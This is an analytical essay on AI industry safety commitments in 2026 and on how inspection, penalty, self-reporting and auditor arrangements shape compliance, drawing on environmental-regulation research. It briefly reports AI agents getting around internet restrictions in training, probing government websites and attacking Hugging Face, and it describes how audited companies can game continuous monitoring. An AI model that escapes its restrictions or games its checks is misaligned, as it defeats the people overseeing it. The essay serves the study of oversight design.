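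The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require many of the same things as the accord, including independent evaluation. Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. President Trump also set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

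Restraint may also get the companies into legal trouble. Private plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Joint restraint can overcome free-riding, but competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to offer less. The German carmakers' agreement on exhaust gases probably made the public worse off, whereas an agreement among AI companies to delay dangerous models could make the public safer. A court would have to distinguish such an agreement from one that mainly protected profits.

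### The case for real restraint

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it was willing to give up money for safety. Anthropic had released a new model only days earlier, so OpenAI risked losing customers to Anthropic. OpenAI found a fault in the model in internal tests that regulators couldn't see. A company that cared only about looking safe could have released the model and hoped that the fault would not show.

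OpenAI might also have shelved the model for commercial reasons. A business that bought an AI agent could be sued if the agent exceeded its instructions and broke into somebody else's network, and OpenAI would probably lose the customer. The decision reduced risk either way, but it may not show that OpenAI gave much weight to harm it wouldn't have to pay for.

The training pauses are harder to judge. OpenAI's pause in August was brief, but a pause to install better safeguards should end once they are in place. The safeguards it added over the summer were evidently not enough, though. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that it paused again in September because an agent had got around internet restrictions during training on the 20th.

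Anthropic's record is also mixed. In February it gave up its unconditional promise to pause development, but in the summer it paused some of its training. Perhaps it didn't need the promise to act responsibly. But it paused only its riskier training environments, whereas the promise covered all development, so the summer pause doesn't show whether Anthropic would stop work on its next model if safety required it and rivals continued.

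### Whether promises bought room to expand

On the second reading, companies promise visible safety so that officials will let them keep growing. The accord fits this reading well. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026). Companies that had spent September asking for binding rules signed a document with no enforceable obligations. AI Central argues that its terms were weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded.

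According to the same blog, every leading AI developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, signing required almost nothing new from them, and a careless company could have signed as easily as a careful one. But the companies agreed in December to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, which suggests at least some didn't yet have everything the accord described.

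To show that the accord gave the companies room to expand, we would need evidence that it made officials more lenient and that the companies grew faster as a result. There is some evidence for the first part. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported after the meeting that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But the White House had already chosen voluntary oversight in June, when the president ordered a scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, so it might have been just as lenient without the accord. The FTC and the states did not become more lenient.

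The evidence that the companies expanded because of the accord is weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI released their September models before the accord existed. Google made its announcement the day after it signed, so it must have planned the announcement well before signing. Any effect on training runs or data centres would take months to appear.

In the accord, the signatories describe the controls as critical to developing the technology safely, even if the law never requires them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Both statements are easy to make, so the companies' choice of auditors and their response when an auditor finds a serious fault will be more informative.

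### Rules as a barrier to rivals

Large companies may want regulation because smaller ones can't afford to comply. If an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost every company $30 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, but one with $60 million would spend half. The large company would profit from the rule if it gained more than $30 million a year from having fewer competitors.

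According to the blog AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has accused AI companies of using safety to lock out competitors in this way. Citing the accord's sentence about future laws, the blog itself argues that if Congress copies the accord, the signatories will have helped write the rules and will already comply with them, while smaller developers will have to pay for new teams and auditors.

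The voluntary framework that officials and leading companies discussed in August may be better evidence. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework private and that smaller developers objected. Companies that attended the meetings can prepare for rules that others can't read, which would give the large companies an advantage even if they never asked for secrecy. Officials may also have had security reasons for keeping the framework private.

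Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that the signatories mainly wanted a barrier against rivals. A voluntary accord doesn't bind rivals that stay out. The signatories also had a good opportunity to ask the president to support a law immediately, but the text leaves legislation for later. The White House may have refused to include anything stronger.

The industry's past lobbying also doesn't fit well with the idea that strict rules mainly burden smaller rivals, because large companies would then have welcomed such rules from the start. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it. In 2025 people in the technology industry set up a $100 million political fund to support AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Large companies may have changed their minds once some kind of law looked inevitable, because a company that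 can't prevent a rule still has a reason to shape it.

OpenAI had called for federal rules before its agents attacked Hugging Face. By June 2026 it had published a blueprint that proposed tests for severe risks, independent audits and a "procurement gate", which would limit government contracts to companies that met the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the blueprint because its main requirements depended on steps that OpenAI hadn't spelled out. Smaller companies could find the procurement gate hard to pass, but it couldn't exclude anyone until somebody had worked out how to run the tests and audits.

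Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. No law required these promises, so the companies would bear the burden even if no rival had to do the same. That is some evidence against the view that they support regulation as a barrier to rivals, as long as the evaluators get real access.

A rule can shut out small companies and still reduce risk. If a small developer can't afford to test a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the public may be better off if it doesn't release the model. The objection that rules keep out small companies is stronger when the rules have high fixed costs and also apply to harmless products. Whether a proposal is good for the public depends on what it requires and whom it covers, and neither can be reliably inferred from the motives of the companies that support it.

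### Why a pause doesn't show what the threat caused

A company that pauses training after an incident has usually learned something about its own technology. It may pause to avoid lawsuits and lost customers, even if it expects no new regulation. The incident also makes regulation more likely, which gives the company a second reason to pause.

Suppose a pause costs a company 40 and prevents another incident that would cost it 200. Pausing also makes a crackdown ten percentage points less likely. A crackdown would cost another 200, so this adds 20 to the benefit.

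| Company's estimate of the chance of another incident | Benefit of pausing, without the threat | Benefit of pausing, with the threat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 30 | Continues either way |
| 15% | 30 | 50 | Pauses only because of the threat |
| 30% | 60 | 80 | Pauses either way |

If the company thought the chance was 5% before the incident, it kept training. If the incident raises its estimate to 15%, the threat of regulation causes the pause, but at 30% the threat makes no difference. An outsider sees an incident followed by a pause in both cases and can't tell whether the threat caused the pause without knowing the company's private estimate.

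Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on what prompted it, which affects whether it looks like a response to the threat of regulation. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites, which would have given the company an obvious reason to worry about officials. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked it to the agent that got around internet restrictions in training, which could have alarmed OpenAI's engineers even if no official had heard of it.

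Better evidence would come from a change in the threat of regulation that was unrelated to any incident. An unexpected election result could cause such a change, as could a court decision that suddenly allowed a state to enforce its law. Researchers could then compare companies that the change affected with similar companies that it didn't. Such comparisons will be difficult because there are only a few leading AI developers, and most of them face the same federal government.

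The order that made Anthropic suspend its models in June comes closest to a test of whether the threat of regulation is enough by itself, because it showed, before the July incidents came to light, that the government was willing to act. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in training only after those incidents, whereas one might have expected them to pause soon after the order if the threat alone were enough. This suggests that the incidents mattered more, although the companies may have become more careful in June in ways outsiders couldn't see. The order could also have made them quicker to pause once something went wrong.

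## Which inspection and penalty rules make cooperation lower risk?

A firm that only compares costs will obey a safety rule if breaking the rule costs more on average. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, applies this reasoning to everything from murder to tax evasion. In its simplest form:

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × size of the penalty

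Suppose complying costs a firm 10 a year, and a regulator inspects half of all firms each year and catches every violation at the firms it inspects. A fine of 20 is then just enough to make the firm comply. If the regulator inspected only 1% of firms, the fine would have to be 1,000. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average cost, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines.

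Regulators can rarely do this. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the research, gives several reasons. Many US states limit the size of fines, and severe penalties that officials hardly ever use can seem unfair. Some corporations also put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with too few assets to pay a large fine.

If the law caps the fine at 12, inspecting half the firms gives an expected fine of 6, and no firm complies. The regulator would have to inspect five-sixths of them every year to get them to comply.

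Yet many firms seem to comply when penalties are weak. Heyes reports that Connecticut issued notices for about 800 pollution violations in an average year but penalized only 21. Those penalties averaged $221, or less than $6 per known violation. An early White House study nevertheless estimated that industrial sources broke air pollution limits only 11% of the time. The true figure may have been higher, because officials tend to count a source as compliant until they can show otherwise.

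### Inspecting firms according to their record

Winston Harrington suggested an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). The regulator keeps two lists, one of firms in good standing and one of suspects, and inspects the suspects much more often. A firm in good standing that is caught breaking the rule becomes a suspect. A suspect that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to good standing.

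In this example, the same firms face a compliance cost of 10 and a maximum fine of 12. Each year, the regulator now inspects 10% of firms in good standing and 90% of suspects, and it returns 10% of compliant suspects to good standing.

- A suspect that violates can expect to pay 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than 10, so it complies.
- A firm in good standing that violates can expect to pay only 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. It also risks becoming a suspect. If it values next year's costs at 90% of this year's, that risk is worth about another 2.8. The total is about 4, so it violates.

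Each year 10% of the firms in good standing become suspects and 10% of the suspects return to good standing, so the two groups stay equal in size. The average inspection rate is still 50%, but half the firms now comply, whereas none did before.

The prospect of release gives suspects a reason to comply besides avoiding the fine, an effect economists call leverage. In this example, a suspect would comply even if doing so cost 15, although the fine can't exceed 12. That firm would never comply if the regulator simply caught and fined every violation.

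Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe it as ironic that the firms in good standing are the ones that violate. This matters for any regulator that rewards a good record with fewer inspections, because the reward also removes much of a firm's reason to keep complying.

The scheme can even reduce compliance if firms have different costs:

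| Cost of complying | Regulator inspects every firm half the time | Regulator inspects according to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always complies | Always complies |
| 5 | Always complies | Complies half the time |
| 10 | Never complies | Complies half the time |
| 15 | Never complies | Complies half the time |
| 20 | Never complies | Never complies |

If three-quarters of firms had a cost of 5 and the rest a cost of 10, switching to the two lists would lower compliance from 75% to 50%. Raymond (1999), in a reply also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, similarly finds that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs.

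A regulator could get firms in good standing to comply by making it costly to be a suspect. Suppose suspects also face a temporary limit on growth that costs them 19 a year. A firm in good standing would then lose about 10.2 on average by violating, slightly more than the cost of complying. All the firms would comply and settle into good standing, and the regulator would need to inspect only 10% of them. This rule would be much harsher if inspectors sometimes failed compliant firms by mistake. Cason and Gangadharan describe Joseph Greenberg's older proposal to add a third list, for habitual offenders, that firms could never leave. It can cut violations dramatically, but if inspectors make mistakes, every firm eventually ends up on the list.

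Harrington's model also treats all violations alike. Compliance half the time may be a reasonable result for a factory that slightly exceeds a pollution limit, but it would be a poor one for a reactor or an AI system that could cause a disaster while its owner is in good standing.

### Whether leverage works in practice

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University. The students chose whether to comply in each round, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Those in good standing faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while suspects faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300.

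When complying cost 200, a suspect's expected fine was only 150, so any strong tendency to comply had to come from the hope of release. The table shows how often players violated:

| Chance of release for a suspect that passed an inspection | Suspects, predicted | Suspects, observed | Good standing, predicted | Good standing, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 49% | 100% | 86% |
| 90% | 0% | 37% | 100% | 89% |

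A better chance of release reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicts. Players responded to the incentives gradually and made more mistakes when the consequences were small. The prediction about firms in good standing was more accurate, since nearly all of those players violated when they could.

Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret because nobody knows what uninspected firms did. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1998 study of American pulp and paper mills by Eric Helland, which found that regulators inspected a mill more often for one or two quarters after catching it in a violation. A 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites by Heather Eckert found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

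Regulators may also tolerate some violations to get compliance elsewhere, as Heyes and Rickman (1999) argue in *Regulatory dealing*. Suppose a company has two plants, complying costs 15 at each, and the maximum fine is 10 per plant. If the regulator fines every violation, the company pays 20 in fines and complies at neither plant. If the regulator offers to ignore violations at one plant in return for compliance at the other, the company pays only 15, so it accepts.

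So leniency towards a cooperative firm doesn't always mean the firm has captured its regulator. But the same offer would make things worse if complying cost 8 at each plant, because the company would have complied at both without it. The offer also has to depend on compliance, and the EPA's apparent leniency towards 33/50 participants mostly did not.

### Escalating penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion, become harsher only if a firm doesn't respond, and ease off again if it reforms. They drew the options as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the wide base in advice or a warning. The levels above it are civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence.

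One argument is that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can impose a much harsher penalty. Persuasion also avoids antagonising firms that broke a rule by mistake. A uniform fine may be too small to deter a determined offender and too harsh for a firm that made an honest mistake.

However, a calculating firm can exploit the milder early penalties. Suppose complying costs 10 a year and the regulator inspects half the firms each year. A firm caught violating gets a warning the first time, a fine of 12 the second time, and a suspension that costs it 100 each time after that. If the firm discounts the future as before, its best strategy is to violate until it has been warned and fined, which takes four years on average, and then comply.

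The regulator can shorten this period by inspecting every firm it has warned. This raises the expected fine after a warning from 6 to 12, so the firm complies as soon as it is warned. It still violates for two years on average before the first inspection, because the regulator warns first offenders instead of fining them, to give honest firms a second chance.

The scheme also depends on the regulator's willingness to use the strongest penalties, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom but not at Davis-Besse.

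Officials who spend years persuading a company may also grow too close to it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations. However, Heyes points out that when an agency spares some violators to get more compliance overall, lawsuits by outsiders against those violators could disrupt that bargain and reduce compliance.

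### Rewarding firms that report themselves

The penalty for a violation can also depend on whether the firm admits it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, prove that a regulator can save money without weakening deterrence if every firm that confesses pays a fixed penalty equal to what it could expect to pay on average if it kept quiet.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms violate a rule, the fine is 12, and the regulator inspects half the firms. A violator can expect to pay 6. If the regulator lets firms that confess pay 6 for certain, all 400 may as well confess. If they do, the regulator has to inspect only half of the other 600, which takes 300 inspections instead of 500.

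The same 400 firms still violate, because violating still costs 6. Self-reporting makes the industry safer only if the regulator uses the 200 spare inspections well, or if reported faults get fixed sooner. It also can't replace inspections, since a firm that expects no inspection has no reason to report a violation.

A generous discount for self-reporting can make firms less careful. If firms that confess pay only 2, a firm that could comply for 5 will violate and report itself instead of complying. But without any discount, a firm may avoid looking for faults. The right penalty for a reported fault therefore depends partly on whether the firm could have prevented the fault or only discovered it.

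The discount for self-reporting may be especially valuable when a quick report limits the damage. Heyes gives the example of an oil tanker whose captain can hide a spill. If the penalty for spilling oil is very high, the captain may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil to the ship, which delays the clean-up. A lower fine for reported spills and a much higher one for hidden spills would avoid this.

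Heavier penalties for false reports don't necessarily make firms pollute less. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) found that when the fine rises in proportion to excess pollution, a firm's actual pollution doesn't depend on how strictly the regulator enforces honest reporting. The firm decides how much to pollute by comparing the cost of removing another tonne with the fine for emitting it, and stricter enforcement of reporting doesn't change either amount.

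The EPA has rewarded self-reporting since 1995. If a firm promptly discloses and corrects a violation, the agency cuts the punitive part of the penalty by 75%, or waives it if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit. The EPA can still take back whatever the firm gained by violating, which keeps the discount from making violations profitable.

Toffel and Short (2011, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*) studied firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. Regulators shifted inspections away from these firms, as they had with 33/50 participants. But the firms' compliance and environmental performance improved, so Toffel and Short concluded that the firms had earned the lighter treatment. Disclosure may be a better signal than joining a voluntary programme because a firm that discloses a violation gives up something that a firm joining a programme doesn't. However,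 the firms chose to disclose, and some might have improved anyway.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined which American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept such promises between 1993 and 2003. Firms were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Firms with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

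Close monitoring and a direct threat therefore seem to have different effects. A firm that makes a promise to escape punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed, but regular inspections give it a lasting reason to keep its promise. The result about poor compliers is awkward for regulators because these are the firms they most want to reform.

### Inspecting at random

The best evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected.

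The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made firms more likely to close. The agency chose which workplaces to inspect at random, so other differences between inspected and uninspected workplaces are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The study measures how an inspection affects the inspected workplace. It doesn't measure how much the threat of inspection improves safety across all workplaces, which is the effect Becker's formula describes. It also covers ordinary injuries, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

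More inspections don't always help, because firms can make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes describes factories that set up "sanitized areas", clean sections that exist only to make an inspector less likely to find the dirty one. In the United States, inspectors must start with remote sensors outside the fence, so a firm can also buy the surrounding land to keep the sensors further away.

In his model, frequent inspections make this kind of concealment more worthwhile, which can increase pollution. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect because they make concealment less effective. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore inspect less often but more thoroughly than simpler models suggest, particularly where firms can easily choose equipment that is hard to check.

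Firms can also contest what inspectors find. William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, said companies challenged four out of every five of his decisions in court. Higher fines give firms more reason to hire lawyers, so raising fines may deter violations less than expected.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments that lack inspectors often require firms to hire private auditors. An auditor that depends on the firm for its income has a reason to overlook faults.

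Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the client will switch auditors, which would cost the auditor $3 million in future profit. If it hides the fault, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, which would cost the auditor $10 million. Reporting costs $1.5 million on average and hiding costs $1 million, so the auditor hides the fault.

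Either of two changes would make the auditor report the fault. If an outside body assigned auditors and the client couldn't dismiss them, reporting would cost the auditor nothing. If someone re-examined enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 20%, hiding the fault would cost the auditor $2 million.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested both changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

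The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The auditors could not punish anyone, but the regulator could act on their reports.

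The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, since the plants in the new system got all of them. It does suggest that an audit can fail because of who controls the auditor, even when the auditor measures the right thing, which Responsible Care's audits didn't do.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, before the year's best-known AI incidents, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed independent audits of the most advanced developers. Auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims were true and compare its practices with outside standards. They would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses its unreleased models.

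Several of the organisations involved already assess AI systems or promote audits, so they could gain from the proposal. Apart from the lead author, the contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies can currently influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it becomes public. They propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A new non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

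| | Gujarat before the experiment | Gujarat during the experiment | September 2026 accord | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The AI company | Undecided, but with limits on shopping around |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company | Undecided; calls for alternatives to payment by the company |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody routinely | Technicians who repeat some measurements | Nobody | A body that can withdraw accreditation |
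| What the auditor sees | Emissions | Emissions | Not specified | Model internals, training, records and staff |

The proposal goes well beyond the accord, but it leaves open how auditors would be paid, which was central in Gujarat. A levy on AI companies could pay for the auditors, and an outside body could assign them. The company would also have to lose the power to dismiss them, because an auditor that expects to be replaced after one bad report has nearly as much reason to be lenient as one the company chose.

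Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI because few auditors are qualified, and one that is good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in groups to cover the skills needed. Checking the auditors would also be harder. A technician can repeat a chimney measurement in an afternoon, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model is safe.

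The depth of an audit also matters. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more access to internal information, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

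The kinds of audit now possible fall short where moral hazard is greatest, because a company could pass them by deceiving its auditors. A good result is therefore better evidence about an honest company than about a dishonest one.

### Gaming continuous monitoring

An AI system can change within days of an audit, so Brundage and colleagues also want continuous monitoring and audit findings that expire when the system changes. But repeated checks let a company choose when and how to misreport.

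*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a safety figure in each of 12 rounds and wants to overstate it by five percentage points. An auditor usually checks four of the rounds.

A company that knows which rounds the auditor will check reports honestly in those and exaggerates in the other eight. The auditor never catches it, even when the rounds are drawn at random, because the company has seen the result. When the auditor keeps the rounds secret, it catches a company that exaggerates every time, usually by the second or third round, and it does so in all 30 runs. In all 30 runs, it also catches companies that try to guess which rounds it will check.

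A company can also exploit the auditor's allowance for chance. The simulated auditor ignores gaps smaller than:

margin = 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

Here *m* is the reported figure and *n* is the number of cases behind it. For a figure of 50% based on 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.1 points, and the auditor notices the exaggeration. If the company reports on only 100 cases, the margin grows to 9.8 points, and the same exaggeration goes unnoticed. More frequent checks don't help, because every report falls within the margin.

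Requiring at least 500 cases solved this problem at the first check, though it would also penalise a company that actually had few cases. Another remedy was to check every round after finding a suspicious gap, much as Harrington's regulator watches suspects more closely. This halved undetected exaggeration by a company that misreported in every round. It had no effect on a company that knew the schedule, because that company never showed a gap when the auditor checked.

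Burnat and Davidson's simulation shows that these tactics can work, but not whether companies use them. It gives the companies no costs or profits, so it can't show whether cheating would be profitable. The result about secrecy probably applies widely, because it depends on little more than whether the company knows the inspection dates. Volkswagen's software exploited a similar weakness by detecting when a car was being tested.

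### Objections about cost and secrecy

Audits cost money and take up engineers' time, and a long audit might delay a product while a rival releases its own. If every developer had to pay, small companies would suffer most. Brundage and colleagues would limit the audits to systems within about a year of the state of the art, start with the lowest level of assurance and automate as much as possible.

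That answers the objection for start-ups that build on other companies' models, but less well for a small developer that is close to the leaders. Audits could also expand faster than the supply of good auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. Companies would then pay to look safe, and the public would gain little.

A regulator could cut costs by auditing a random sample of companies instead of all of them. But with only a handful of leading developers, this would save little and could leave the most dangerous one unexamined for years. It makes more sense to audit every company and choose at random which models, records or training runs to inspect.

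AI companies also have good reasons to keep secrets. An auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They propose that a few auditors look at the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a summary, while the board, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report.

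Publishing only a summary of an audit makes leaks less likely, but it also makes the auditor harder to check, because readers can't tell whether the auditor missed something or softened its findings. If AI audits stay mostly private, without the resident government inspectors that nuclear plants have, someone outside the company and the audit firm would need the full reports and the expertise to question them.

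Companies may resist sharing those reports if officials can use them as grounds for punishment. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as no one escapes liability for harm. A company could receive similar protection for faults it finds and fixes promptly. As with other self-reporting, the protection shouldn't make it cheaper to cause and admit a fault than to prevent it.
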